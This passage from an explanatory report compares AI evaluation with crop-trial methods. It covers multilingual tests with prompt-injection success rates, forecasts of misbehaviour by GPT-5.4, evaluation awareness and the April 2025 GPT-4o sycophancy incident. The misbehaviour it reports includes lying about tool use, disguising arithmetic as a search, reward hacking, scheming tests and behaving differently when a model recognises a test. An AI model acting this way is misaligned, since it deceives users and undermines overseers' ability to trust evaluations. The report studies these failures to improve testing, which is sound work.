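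This exercise was only partly a ring trial, because Singapore ran the models in all ten languages and institutes then scored the responses in languages their staff knew. A low score in Kiswahili could therefore reflect the models' behaviour or the Kenyan annotators' standards. In one case, the models gave similar answers in English and French to a question about disabling copyright protection, but only the French annotator judged the answer detailed enough to act on.

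Local law also affected the scoring. The Canadian annotators noted that a request about *The Waste Land* no longer tested copyright infringement, because T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the responses. The annotators were therefore a minor source of mismatches, but still large enough to affect small differences between languages.

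Japan and Australia also ran the models themselves with the same settings, on slightly different computing set-ups. Japan's run included prompt injections, which are inputs designed to make a model disobey its original instructions. Against one model, these succeeded 26.3% of the time in English and 63.7% in Japanese. Against the other, they succeeded 23% of the time in English and 33% in Japanese. Switching to Japanese raised the success rate by 37 percentage points for the first model and 10 for the second. This is a large interaction between model and language, but not a reversal, because the second model was more resistant in both languages.

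Comparing these figures with Singapore's would not isolate the effect of the institute. Japan scored its own run automatically, while the main results relied on human annotators. The automatic judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses in the main exercise.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested AI agents. One part used 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and the tasks involved fraud or leaks of private information. Singapore again ran the main tests. The larger of the two models acted safely in 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller one in 23%. The larger model did better in every language, and the gap was widest in English.

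Two automatic judges disagreed with the human annotators on 15–41% of tasks, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Institutes that relied on these judges alone could mistake poor judging in one language for a change in the models' behaviour. A few agents also showed evaluation awareness, for example by remarking that a task was a simulation.

The cybersecurity part of the exercise came closer to a ring trial. Teams from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two models on two sets of hacking tasks. They started from common settings, with ten attempts at each task, and then each team varied different settings, generally one at a time. Changing the instructions or removing a tool had no clear effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced the success of Model E but not Model F. Seah and colleagues suggest that Model F's other settings may have limited the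 randomness.

The final statistical analysis included the model, the benchmark and the settings, but not the institute. If only one team tested a setting, any effect of quirks in that team's procedure would look like an effect of the setting. Comparing the teams' results in the settings they shared would show how large these effects were.

### Average and dependable performance

An average can also hide how often a model fails on a task it sometimes completes. The institutes' cybersecurity tests allowed ten attempts at each task. In one benchmark, Model F both succeeded and failed at least once on 57% of the tasks, and Model E did so on 49%.

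Even a model with a high average can be undependable. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try. If it always fails the same 3%, it will still answer 97% correctly five times in a row. If it instead has an independent 3% chance of failing on each try at any question, it will answer only about 86% (0.97⁵) correctly all five times. A large drop from the single-try score therefore means that the errors are scattered over many questions. The share answered correctly every time also falls as testers add tries, so a comparison is fair only if every model gets the same number.

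How much consistency matters depends on the use. A programmer who can check the result and try again may care most about average performance, while a bank that lets an agent make payments needs the agent to be right every time. A farmer who could not survive one failed harvest would similarly have reason to prefer a dependable variety over one with a higher average yield.

In the institutes' main tests on fraud and leaks, the two agents attempted each task only once in each language, so the results cannot show how dependable they were. A developer who wants to measure dependability has to repeat every task several times, even though repetition adds little to the precision of an average.

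### Contexts chosen for convenience

Most of these experiments are limited because researchers chose contexts that were available or seemed likely to cause trouble, instead of sampling them from a defined population of uses. The institutes, for example, chose languages their staff spoke fluently. Breeders also use convenient sites, as Yan found in Canada, but they usually know which farms the sites should represent.

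A test's result can depend on which contexts it includes. In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, Żatuchin (2026) analysed 12,933 answers from three AI providers about 20 brands, in eight languages. An automatic classifier scored how positive or negative each answer was. Language accounted for 26.5% of the variance in scores, but only 5.1% without English. Leaving out any other language barely changed the 26.5% figure.

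English answers received 591 of the 668 negative scores. Of the eight languages in the data, only English was used to train the classifier to recognise sentiment. Żatuchin could not tell whether the English answers were more negative or the classifier worked differently in English. The analysis did not estimate whether the providers' ranking changed with language.

A single prompt can have a similar effect. On MMLU, Messing excluded a fifth wording because many of the models' answers to it were cut off. That wording did not tell the models to answer with a letter. Including it and marking the cut-off answers wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Excluding it was reasonable for measuring knowledge, but a developer whose users often leave out such instructions would want to know about the failures.

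The share of variance due to differences between models also depends on which models are tested. On MT-Bench, it fell from 4.5% to 2.8% when Anand kept only the ten most capable models. A developer choosing between two successive versions has the same difficulty telling similar models apart.

How much a problem lowers a model's performance in use depends on how often it occurs. Romanou and colleagues tested word-level changes, such as typing errors, and the most harmful one lowered GPT-5's accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average. If 5% of users' messages contained errors that severe, the loss over all messages would be about 0.45 points. If half did, it would be 4.5 points. The experiment didn't measure how common such errors are.

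Testing only a few contexts also leaves the variance components uncertain. In Kishore's example, the estimated variance in strictness between three models is 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. More contexts would narrow that interval. For the estimate to apply to actual use, a developer would also have to define the population, such as all conversations with the current model in one month, and draw the test contexts from it at random.

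## Forecasting deployment from samples of real use

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated how often an unreleased model would misbehave after release by having it replay a random sample of past conversations with OpenAI's models. They call this method *deployment simulation*.

A breeder would call the conversations a sample of the target population of environments. Random sampling also weights each kind of use by how common it is. If 3% of users' messages are about medicine, about 3% of the sampled messages will be too, whereas someone who writes test questions by hand has to guess the proportion.

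### How a simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
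4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list and fix the instructions for an AI grader, which labels each reply. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that misbehaviour.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the actual rates with the forecasts.

Suppose the grader labels 20 of 200,000 replies as hateful. The forecast is 10 per 100,000, with a standard error of √20/200,000, or about 2.2 per 100,000. This error covers only chance variation in the sample, not the grader's mistakes or differences between last month's conversations and next month's. A simulation can also miss rare behaviour entirely. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit for its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages.

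The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation misses how users would have reacted to that reply. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Their forecasts apply to only part of the models' use, because the sample excluded business customers, the API, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

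The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involve deceiving the user, for example by inventing the results of a tool. In one of these, *calculator hacking*, the model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic but presents it as a search.

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore could not have influenced these forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

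The table shows six of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
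| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. The team compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, on nine kinds of harmful content over three releases. In 13 of these 27 cases, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six failures concerned extremism, where they drew no unsafe replies from either the old or the new model and so predicted no change.

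A developer does not know before release which changes will be large. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the hard prompts were right in 9 and the simulation in 8. Only four of the 13 large changes concerned GPT-5.4, the one model with blind forecasts. The simulation was right in all four and the hard prompts in two.

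Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the actual rate were 10, the forecast would typically be about 15 or 6.7. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91. But ChatGPT invents facts about 70 times as often as it produces extremist content, so forecasts can correlate highly with actual rates just by separating common behaviours from rare ones.

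### No better than assuming no change

Before looking at the outcomes, the team predicted that the simulation would beat the simple rule that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was closer than the rule for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

The score measures how probable each forecast made the observed number of cases, so common kinds of misbehaviour affect it most. The simulation lost more on invented facts and calculator hacking than it gained on the 11 kinds where it did better, combined. It predicted that calculator hacking would fall to 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Assuming no change would have given 11.0.

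The simple rule did well because many rates barely moved. The simulation was closer than the rule for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Hrachov and colleagues' weather models for rice likewise hardly beat a simple baseline. But a developer tests a new model mainly to find out whether something has changed, and the simple rule can never predict a change.

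The simulation's forecast rates were more accurate than those from the hard prompts for 6 of 9 kinds of harmful content (p = 0.047). This result is weaker than it looks, because the team corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, the simulation's rates were more accurate for 8 of 9.

There is less evidence about the search for new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective audit showed that simulated replies would have revealed it before release. Williams and colleagues know of no other new misalignment in ChatGPT over the period, so the method has passed only one test, on a fairly common behaviour. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The team concludes that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, but this assumes that the audit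 detects anything that appears at least ten times.

### Old conversations or an unrealistic test

A forecast from crop trials can fail because the trial sites differ from the farms, or because staff manage trial plots differently from how farmers manage their fields. Deployment simulation has two similar sources of error. The old conversations may differ from the ones people will have with the new model, and the test environment may differ from the live product.

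Williams and colleagues separated the two after release by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Suppose a forecast based on old conversations is 6 per 100,000, the replay of the new model's own conversations gives 4, and the actual rate is 12. Then

forecast/actual = (6/4) × (4/12) = 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5.

The old conversations made the forecast 1.5 times too high, and the test environment made it three times too low. The errors partly cancelled, so the forecast was half the actual rate.

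For GPT-5.4, the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since corrected that difference. The error from using old conversations may grow when a model gains new abilities or tools, because people will then use it differently. The successive GPT-5 models in the study were too similar to test this.

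A breeder would use a control variety to correct the first kind of error. GPT-5.2 can serve as the control because its actual rates are known before GPT-5.4's release. For harassment, the simulation gave a rate of 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, but the actual rate was 56.0, or 1.49 times as high. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by 1.49 gives 54.4, which is much closer to the actual 63.4. Across all nine kinds of harmful content in the hard-prompt comparison, however, this correction reduces the average error only from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4, and it makes several forecasts worse. A control corrects only errors that affect both models equally, and the calculator-hacking forecast suggests that some errors affect one model much more than another.

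### Agents and their tools

Agents are the hardest to test realistically. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools instead. For about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff, they gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator lacked the extra materials, and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had them. Random guessing would give 50%.

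The original session helps most when the new model makes the same tool calls as the old one. The more its calls differ, the more results the imitator has to invent. The simulation is therefore least reliable where the two models differ most, which is where a developer most needs the forecast.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, includes forecasts based on internal Codex sessions. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the simulation covered more than 54,000 tasks, and Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that drop could be due to missed problems, because OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, and the graders in the GPT-5 study read the models' written reasoning to detect deception.

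### Rates that change within a deployment

Williams and colleagues also tracked misbehaviour week by week for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than it did from one model to the next. But for the kinds that changed most, replacing the model made the larger difference.

This suggests that a season for an AI system can be as short as a few weeks, but the cause is uncertain. During the deployments, OpenAI updated the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and made other adjustments. A change in the rate could come from new instructions, new kinds of conversation, or chance. With about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks, a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies would appear about three times in an average week, but could easily appear once or five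 times.

Deployment simulation could separate these causes. If a developer replayed each week's conversations with the same model and system prompt, any lasting change in the rate would have to come from the conversations. Replaying them with two models would show whether the change was the same for both. If it differed, that interaction could affect which model the developer chooses.

Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, since these should most resemble the next ones. That is sensible if use is moving steadily in one direction, but if it fluctuates around a stable average, a sample from many weeks will give a better forecast.

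### A plant cannot know it is in a trial

A wheat plant responds to soil, water and disease in the same way whether or not a breeder will weigh its grain, but a language model can recognise a test and may behave better because of it. This *evaluation awareness* is the most fundamental difference between testing crops and testing AI. If trial plots receive more fertiliser than farms do, a breeder can measure the difference and allow for it. An AI developer has no comparable way to measure how a model would have behaved if it had mistaken the test for real use.

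Williams and colleagues examined how recognisable different tests are by giving transcripts of GPT-5.2 at work to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from real use or a test. They also had monitors check GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how others were overseeing or grading it. The table compares real use and simulated use with two groups of alignment tests. One tests for *scheming* (secretly pursuing unwanted goals) and the other for *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

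| Share of transcripts | Real use | Simulated use | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.08% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The detector also identified ordinary tests of mathematics, coding and research questions, and its success rate ranged from 98.9% to 100% across all the groups of tests. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called *solution.py*. The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

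Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. The detector identified nearly every scheming test, but in 8 of the 15 sets of these tests the monitor found no remark in GPT-5.2's reasoning about being tested. Most of the 26.8% came from one large set that gave the model a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation.

These results show that replayed conversations remove the obvious signs of a test. This makes forecasts of common misbehaviour more credible, because the model has little reason to act differently in the simulation. The forecast would still be valid if the model suspected a test equally often in the simulation and in real use, and reacted in the same way. But a clue that appears in only one setting, such as a tool that returns an implausible result, could make the forecast wrong. The detector judged one transcript at a time and may have missed subtle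 clues that a more capable model might notice.

The method also does not help with dangers too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary conversations. Developers still have to construct scenarios for those, which models may recognise as tests. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-6 Astra, found that the model recognised tests more often. Transformer, an AI news site, reports that Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

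### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers usually cannot replay a company's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to share their chats. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of the conversations with five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with actual rates of misalignment in ChatGPT.

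The forecasts were rough but informative, considering that the WildChat conversations were two to three years old. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, they were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when Williams and colleagues used recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. They also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the actual rate, although the original conversations came from models without this fault.

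Forecasts from WildChat were much less accurate for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other kinds. That figure probably exaggerates the typical failure, because a few forecasts close to zero can greatly inflate an average of raw ratios. The average error across all eight kinds of misalignment, including these six, was 3.6 times. But forecasts for the agentic kinds were also significantly worse on a second measure that allows for chance in small counts.

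The failure arose because the WildChat sample consisted mostly of short chats, which contain few of the long tasks in which an agent might claim to have done work it had not. About two-thirds of the chats had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A breeder would have the same problem predicting yields on irrigated land from trials on dry land.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an automated audit by the AI company Anthropic that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order. This agreement might mean that ordinary behaviour predicts dangerous behaviour, but Sheahan and Carroll caution that both scores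 may instead reflect common faults, such as making things up, much as one general factor explains most of the variation in benchmark scores.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week trial in which staff from the AI research group will work at OpenAI and assess how well the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. This independent check is useful because OpenAI's own researchers made both the forecasts and the measurements in the GPT-5 study.

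### Recruited users in NIST's pilot

Replayed conversations cannot show how people respond to a new system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included such responses in the pilot of its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of seven applications from five organisations.

Each application had at least one of three tasks, which stood in for more serious risks. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, explain that a TV guide that must not reveal spoilers represented access to dangerous information. A meal planner represented worse service for some groups of people, and a travel planner represented confident false statements. Every application went through three kinds of test:

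- In *model testing*, an engineer entered scripted prompts to check that the application worked as claimed.
- In *red teaming*, people tried to make it break its rules.
- In *field testing*, recruited users pursued the task with their own choice of series, diet or journey.

Red teaming resembles the managed stress trials in which breeders impose drought, while field testing is closer to a trial on a working farm. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 US residents enrolled in the red teaming in September and October 2024. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) scores three of the applications using data from only 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, along with expert annotations of 196 sessions. Scores run from 0 to 10, with higher scores indicating a greater risk that the application will not work properly.

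| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The scripted prompts made two of the applications look safer than people found them, and made the third, the meal planner, look less safe. Each application's overall score was the highest of its three results, so the meal planner's score came entirely from model testing, which used only eight scripted prompts for this task.

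Greenberg and colleagues suggest three reasons for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed faults that expert annotators noticed, the model may have handled scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not have resembled real use. The annotators also rated the field-test dialogues. On the five questions they answered for both kinds of test, their average score was 6.30 for the scripted dialogues and 2.84 for the field tests. Users missing faults therefore can't explain most of the gap, although the samples were small and chance may have contributed.

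Across all seven applications, annotators labelled 508 dialogues. Of the 267 judgements that NIST (2025) calls calibrated, 49 (18%) were that an application had broken its rules. Among the uncalibrated judgements, the share was 29%, excluding 111 cases in which the annotators could not decide. Neither percentage estimates how often the applications would break their rules in ordinary use, because both include dialogues in which people were trying to make them do so.

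The field testers' conversations were also not a random sample of real use. The testers knew they were taking part in a test, NIST assigned their tasks, and the whole pilot was in English. But they could ask follow-up questions and say whether they would cook the recommended meal or take the trip, which replayed conversations don't allow.

NIST warns against using the scores to compare the three applications because each had a different task. A crop trial would have the same problem if each variety were grown at a different site. A later AI trial could give several applications the same task and have each user try them in random order.

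## Randomised rollouts among live users

A developer can study ordinary use, rather than the assigned tasks of NIST's recruited testers, by giving a new version to some live users and keeping the rest on the current one. The developer can make this an experiment by randomly choosing who gets the new version first, for the same reason that breeders draw lots for plots. Users still waiting act as a *concurrent control*, a comparison group observed over the same period, so a news event or a new method of attack can reach both groups at the same time.

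### What chance adds

In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 UK general practices either to receive an AI stethoscope or to carry on as usual. Practices with the device diagnosed heart failure 0.94 times as often as the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). This is an *intention-to-treat* comparison, which means it compares practices by the group they were assigned to, whether or not their doctors used the device.

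The team also found that patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients from the control practices. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out that this comparison is not randomised and depends on how well the researchers matched the patients. Doctors may also use the stethoscope more often when they already suspect heart trouble, which would raise the figure even if the device were useless.

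Both results could be right. The practices recorded 12,725 examinations among about 702,000 registered patients, so a real benefit to the few people examined would hardly change the total. Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that use declined in some practices because the device added steps to routine care. A health service deciding whether to buy the device needs the intention-to-treat result, since its own doctors might use it just as little.

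Without random assignment, even a very large rollout is hard to interpret. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* covers 166,468 admissions to three South Korean hospitals, which introduced AI warnings at different times. The warnings were associated with 21% fewer cardiac arrests on the wards and 15% fewer deaths in hospital. But the introduction dates were not randomly assigned, so other improvements at the hospitals might explain part of the difference.

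### Randomising individual users

An *A/B test* randomly assigns each user to version A or version B. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after safety checks the company tries a promising ChatGPT update on a small number of users. It then compares their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they use the product.

In a randomised rollout, users take the place of plots. A developer can have thousands of users, so it can estimate the average effect precisely, but that average can hide opposite effects in different places. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, tested Microsoft's AI office assistant on more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms. Licences were assigned at random within each firm, so every firm had its own control group, like a block in a field trial.

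Workers with a licence spent 12.3 fewer minutes a week reading email than workers without one. About 38% of them used Copilot in a given week. If a licence has no effect on people who don't use it, the saving per user is about 12.3/0.38 = 32 minutes a week. The team's fuller calculation gave 31 minutes.

Time in meetings hardly changed on average, but it rose significantly at six firms, by about 26 minutes a week, and fell significantly at six others, by about 25 minutes. Among 56 firms, chance alone would produce about three significant results at the 5% level, so 12 suggests a real crossover interaction between the tool and the firm. These figures for minutes gained and lost are probably overestimates, because the team singled out the firms with the clearest results.

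Firms also differed in how much they used the tool. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a fuller analysis of 7,137 workers at 66 firms, reports that workers with a licence used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. The firm alone explained 26% of the variation in use between workers, and workers' earlier habits explained 12%. An A/B test at one firm with high use would therefore be a poor guide to results at other firms.

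### An AI assistant in 16 Kenyan clinics

Sometimes a developer cannot randomise each person affected. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an assistant based on GPT-4o that read clinicians' notes and advised on diagnosis and treatment. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers rather than patients, because an officer could not realistically forget the assistant's advice from one patient to the next.

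Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. But after the team adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the assistant (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because the two groups had different mixes of clinics and officers. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at Zimmerman for other reasons, the raw comparison would make the assistant look worse. Balancing the groups within each clinic, as breeders do within each block, makes a result depend less on such adjustments.

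The estimated effect favoured the assistant at 14 of the 16 clinics, but each clinic's estimate is imprecise because the trial recorded only 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the logarithm of the odds ratio varied between clinics with a standard deviation of 0.22, which means that a typical clinic's odds ratio would differ from the average by a factor of about 1.25. But the plausible range for the standard deviation extended to 0.67, which corresponds to a factor of almost 2. The trial therefore cannot rule out that the assistant helps at some clinics and does harm at others.

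Expert reviewers did rate the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. An earlier study of a similar tool in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. Better records and decisions are easier to detect than better health, and they do not guarantee that patients' health improves.

### Switching sites in random order

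In a *stepped-wedge trial*, every site starts with the current system, and the sites switch to the new one in random order until all of them have it. This suits an organisation that intends to introduce a system everywhere but can train staff at only a few sites at a time. *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse*, for example, describes ten hospitals that switched to a new procedure, one every two weeks.

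Suppose four sites use an AI system and receive a quality score in each of five periods. The developer draws lots, and the sites switch to a new system in the order C, A, D, B. The scores are invented, and those in bold are from the new system.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site C | 60 | **66** | **67** | **69** | **70** |
| Site A | 70 | 72 | **77** | **79** | **80** |
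| Site D | 66 | 68 | 69 | **75** | **76** |
| Site B | 74 | 76 | 77 | 79 | **84** |

Every site gained 10 points between the first period and the last, so someone who compared only those two periods would attribute all 10 to the new system. But in period 2, when only site C switched, C gained 6 points and the other three sites gained 2 each. Those 2 points must have come from something that changed everywhere, such as users' growing experience, so the new system accounts for the other 4 points of C's gain. At the later steps, the site that switched gained 5, 6 and 5 points, while the others gained 1, 2 and 1, a difference of 4 each time. Changes shared by all sites therefore account for 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6 of the 10 points.

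Real scores contain error, so an analyst combines all the periods in one model:

score = overall mean + site + period + effect of the new system + error.

This is the breeder's model for a two-way table with one term added. It has two weak points. In period 5 no site still has the old system, so the analyst can compare B only with sites that switched earlier. If those sites are still improving as their users learn the new system, the model will underestimate B's gain. The model also cannot separate the effect of the system from that of a local event that coincides with the switch, such as the arrival of better staff at site A in period 3.

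Adding sites reduces the second problem. Four sites can switch in only 24 possible orders, so a test based purely on the random order cannot give a p-value below 1/24, or about 4%. Ten sites have more than 3.6 million possible orders. Some organisations switch the readiest sites first, as *Implementation of a cardiovascular toolkit in primary care increased women Veterans' engagement* describes, but those sites might have improved anyway. A developer who starts with chosen partners has the same difficulty.

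Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, applied the design to 66 clinicians at UW Health in Wisconsin. The 24-week trial randomly assigned each clinician to receive an AI scribe, which listened to appointments and drafted the notes, in week 1, 7 or 13. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports a 20% reduction in burnout and 21 fewer minutes spent on notes. The scribe also appeared to cut out-of-hours work by 30 minutes, but this reduction fell to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant when Afshar and Baumann removed the top 3% of observations to deal with errors in the data.

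Every clinician had the scribe from week 13, so the second half of the trial had no concurrent control. The vendor could also update the scribe at any time without telling the researchers. The researchers tracked daily use and documentation for sudden changes, but could not guarantee that the scribe in week 15 was the one they had tested in week 2.

### Shadow runs and canary releases

Engineers have two other ways to limit the damage from a faulty update, and neither has to involve random assignment. One is a *shadow run*, in which the new version answers copies of live requests but users see only the current version's answers. Both versions answer the same requests, so the comparison is paired, but like deployment simulation it cannot show how users would react to the new answers.

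In a *canary release*, a small share of users, perhaps 1%, receives the new version while engineers watch for problems. If the engineers choose these users at random and compare them with everyone else, the release is also a small A/B test. But if the first users are employees or volunteers, any difference between the groups may reflect who they are rather than the new version. Canary releases work well for detecting crashes, which engineers can recognise without a control group, but less well for detecting slight changes in behaviour.

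In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a staged procedure on simulated robots. Each new version of a skill had to pass isolated tests and a shadow run before it could control the robot. The shadow runs revealed 40% of the regressions that the isolated tests alone could not show. Installing every update immediately gave a slightly higher success rate, 72.9% against 67.4% for the staged procedure, but by the sixth round of updates 60% of the activations were unsafe, while the staged procedure had none. Restoring the old version after a new one began to drift worked in only about 80% of cases, so a developer should test the rollback as well as the update.

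### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Random assignment does not help if nobody measures the outcome that matters. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning inclined to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

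The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. Agricultural researchers similarly test fertilisers in combination because two treatments that each help alone may do harm together.

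OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its offline tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, by varunprajan, quotes a New York Times investigation which reported that these users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the good figures, and it decided to release the update.

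The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

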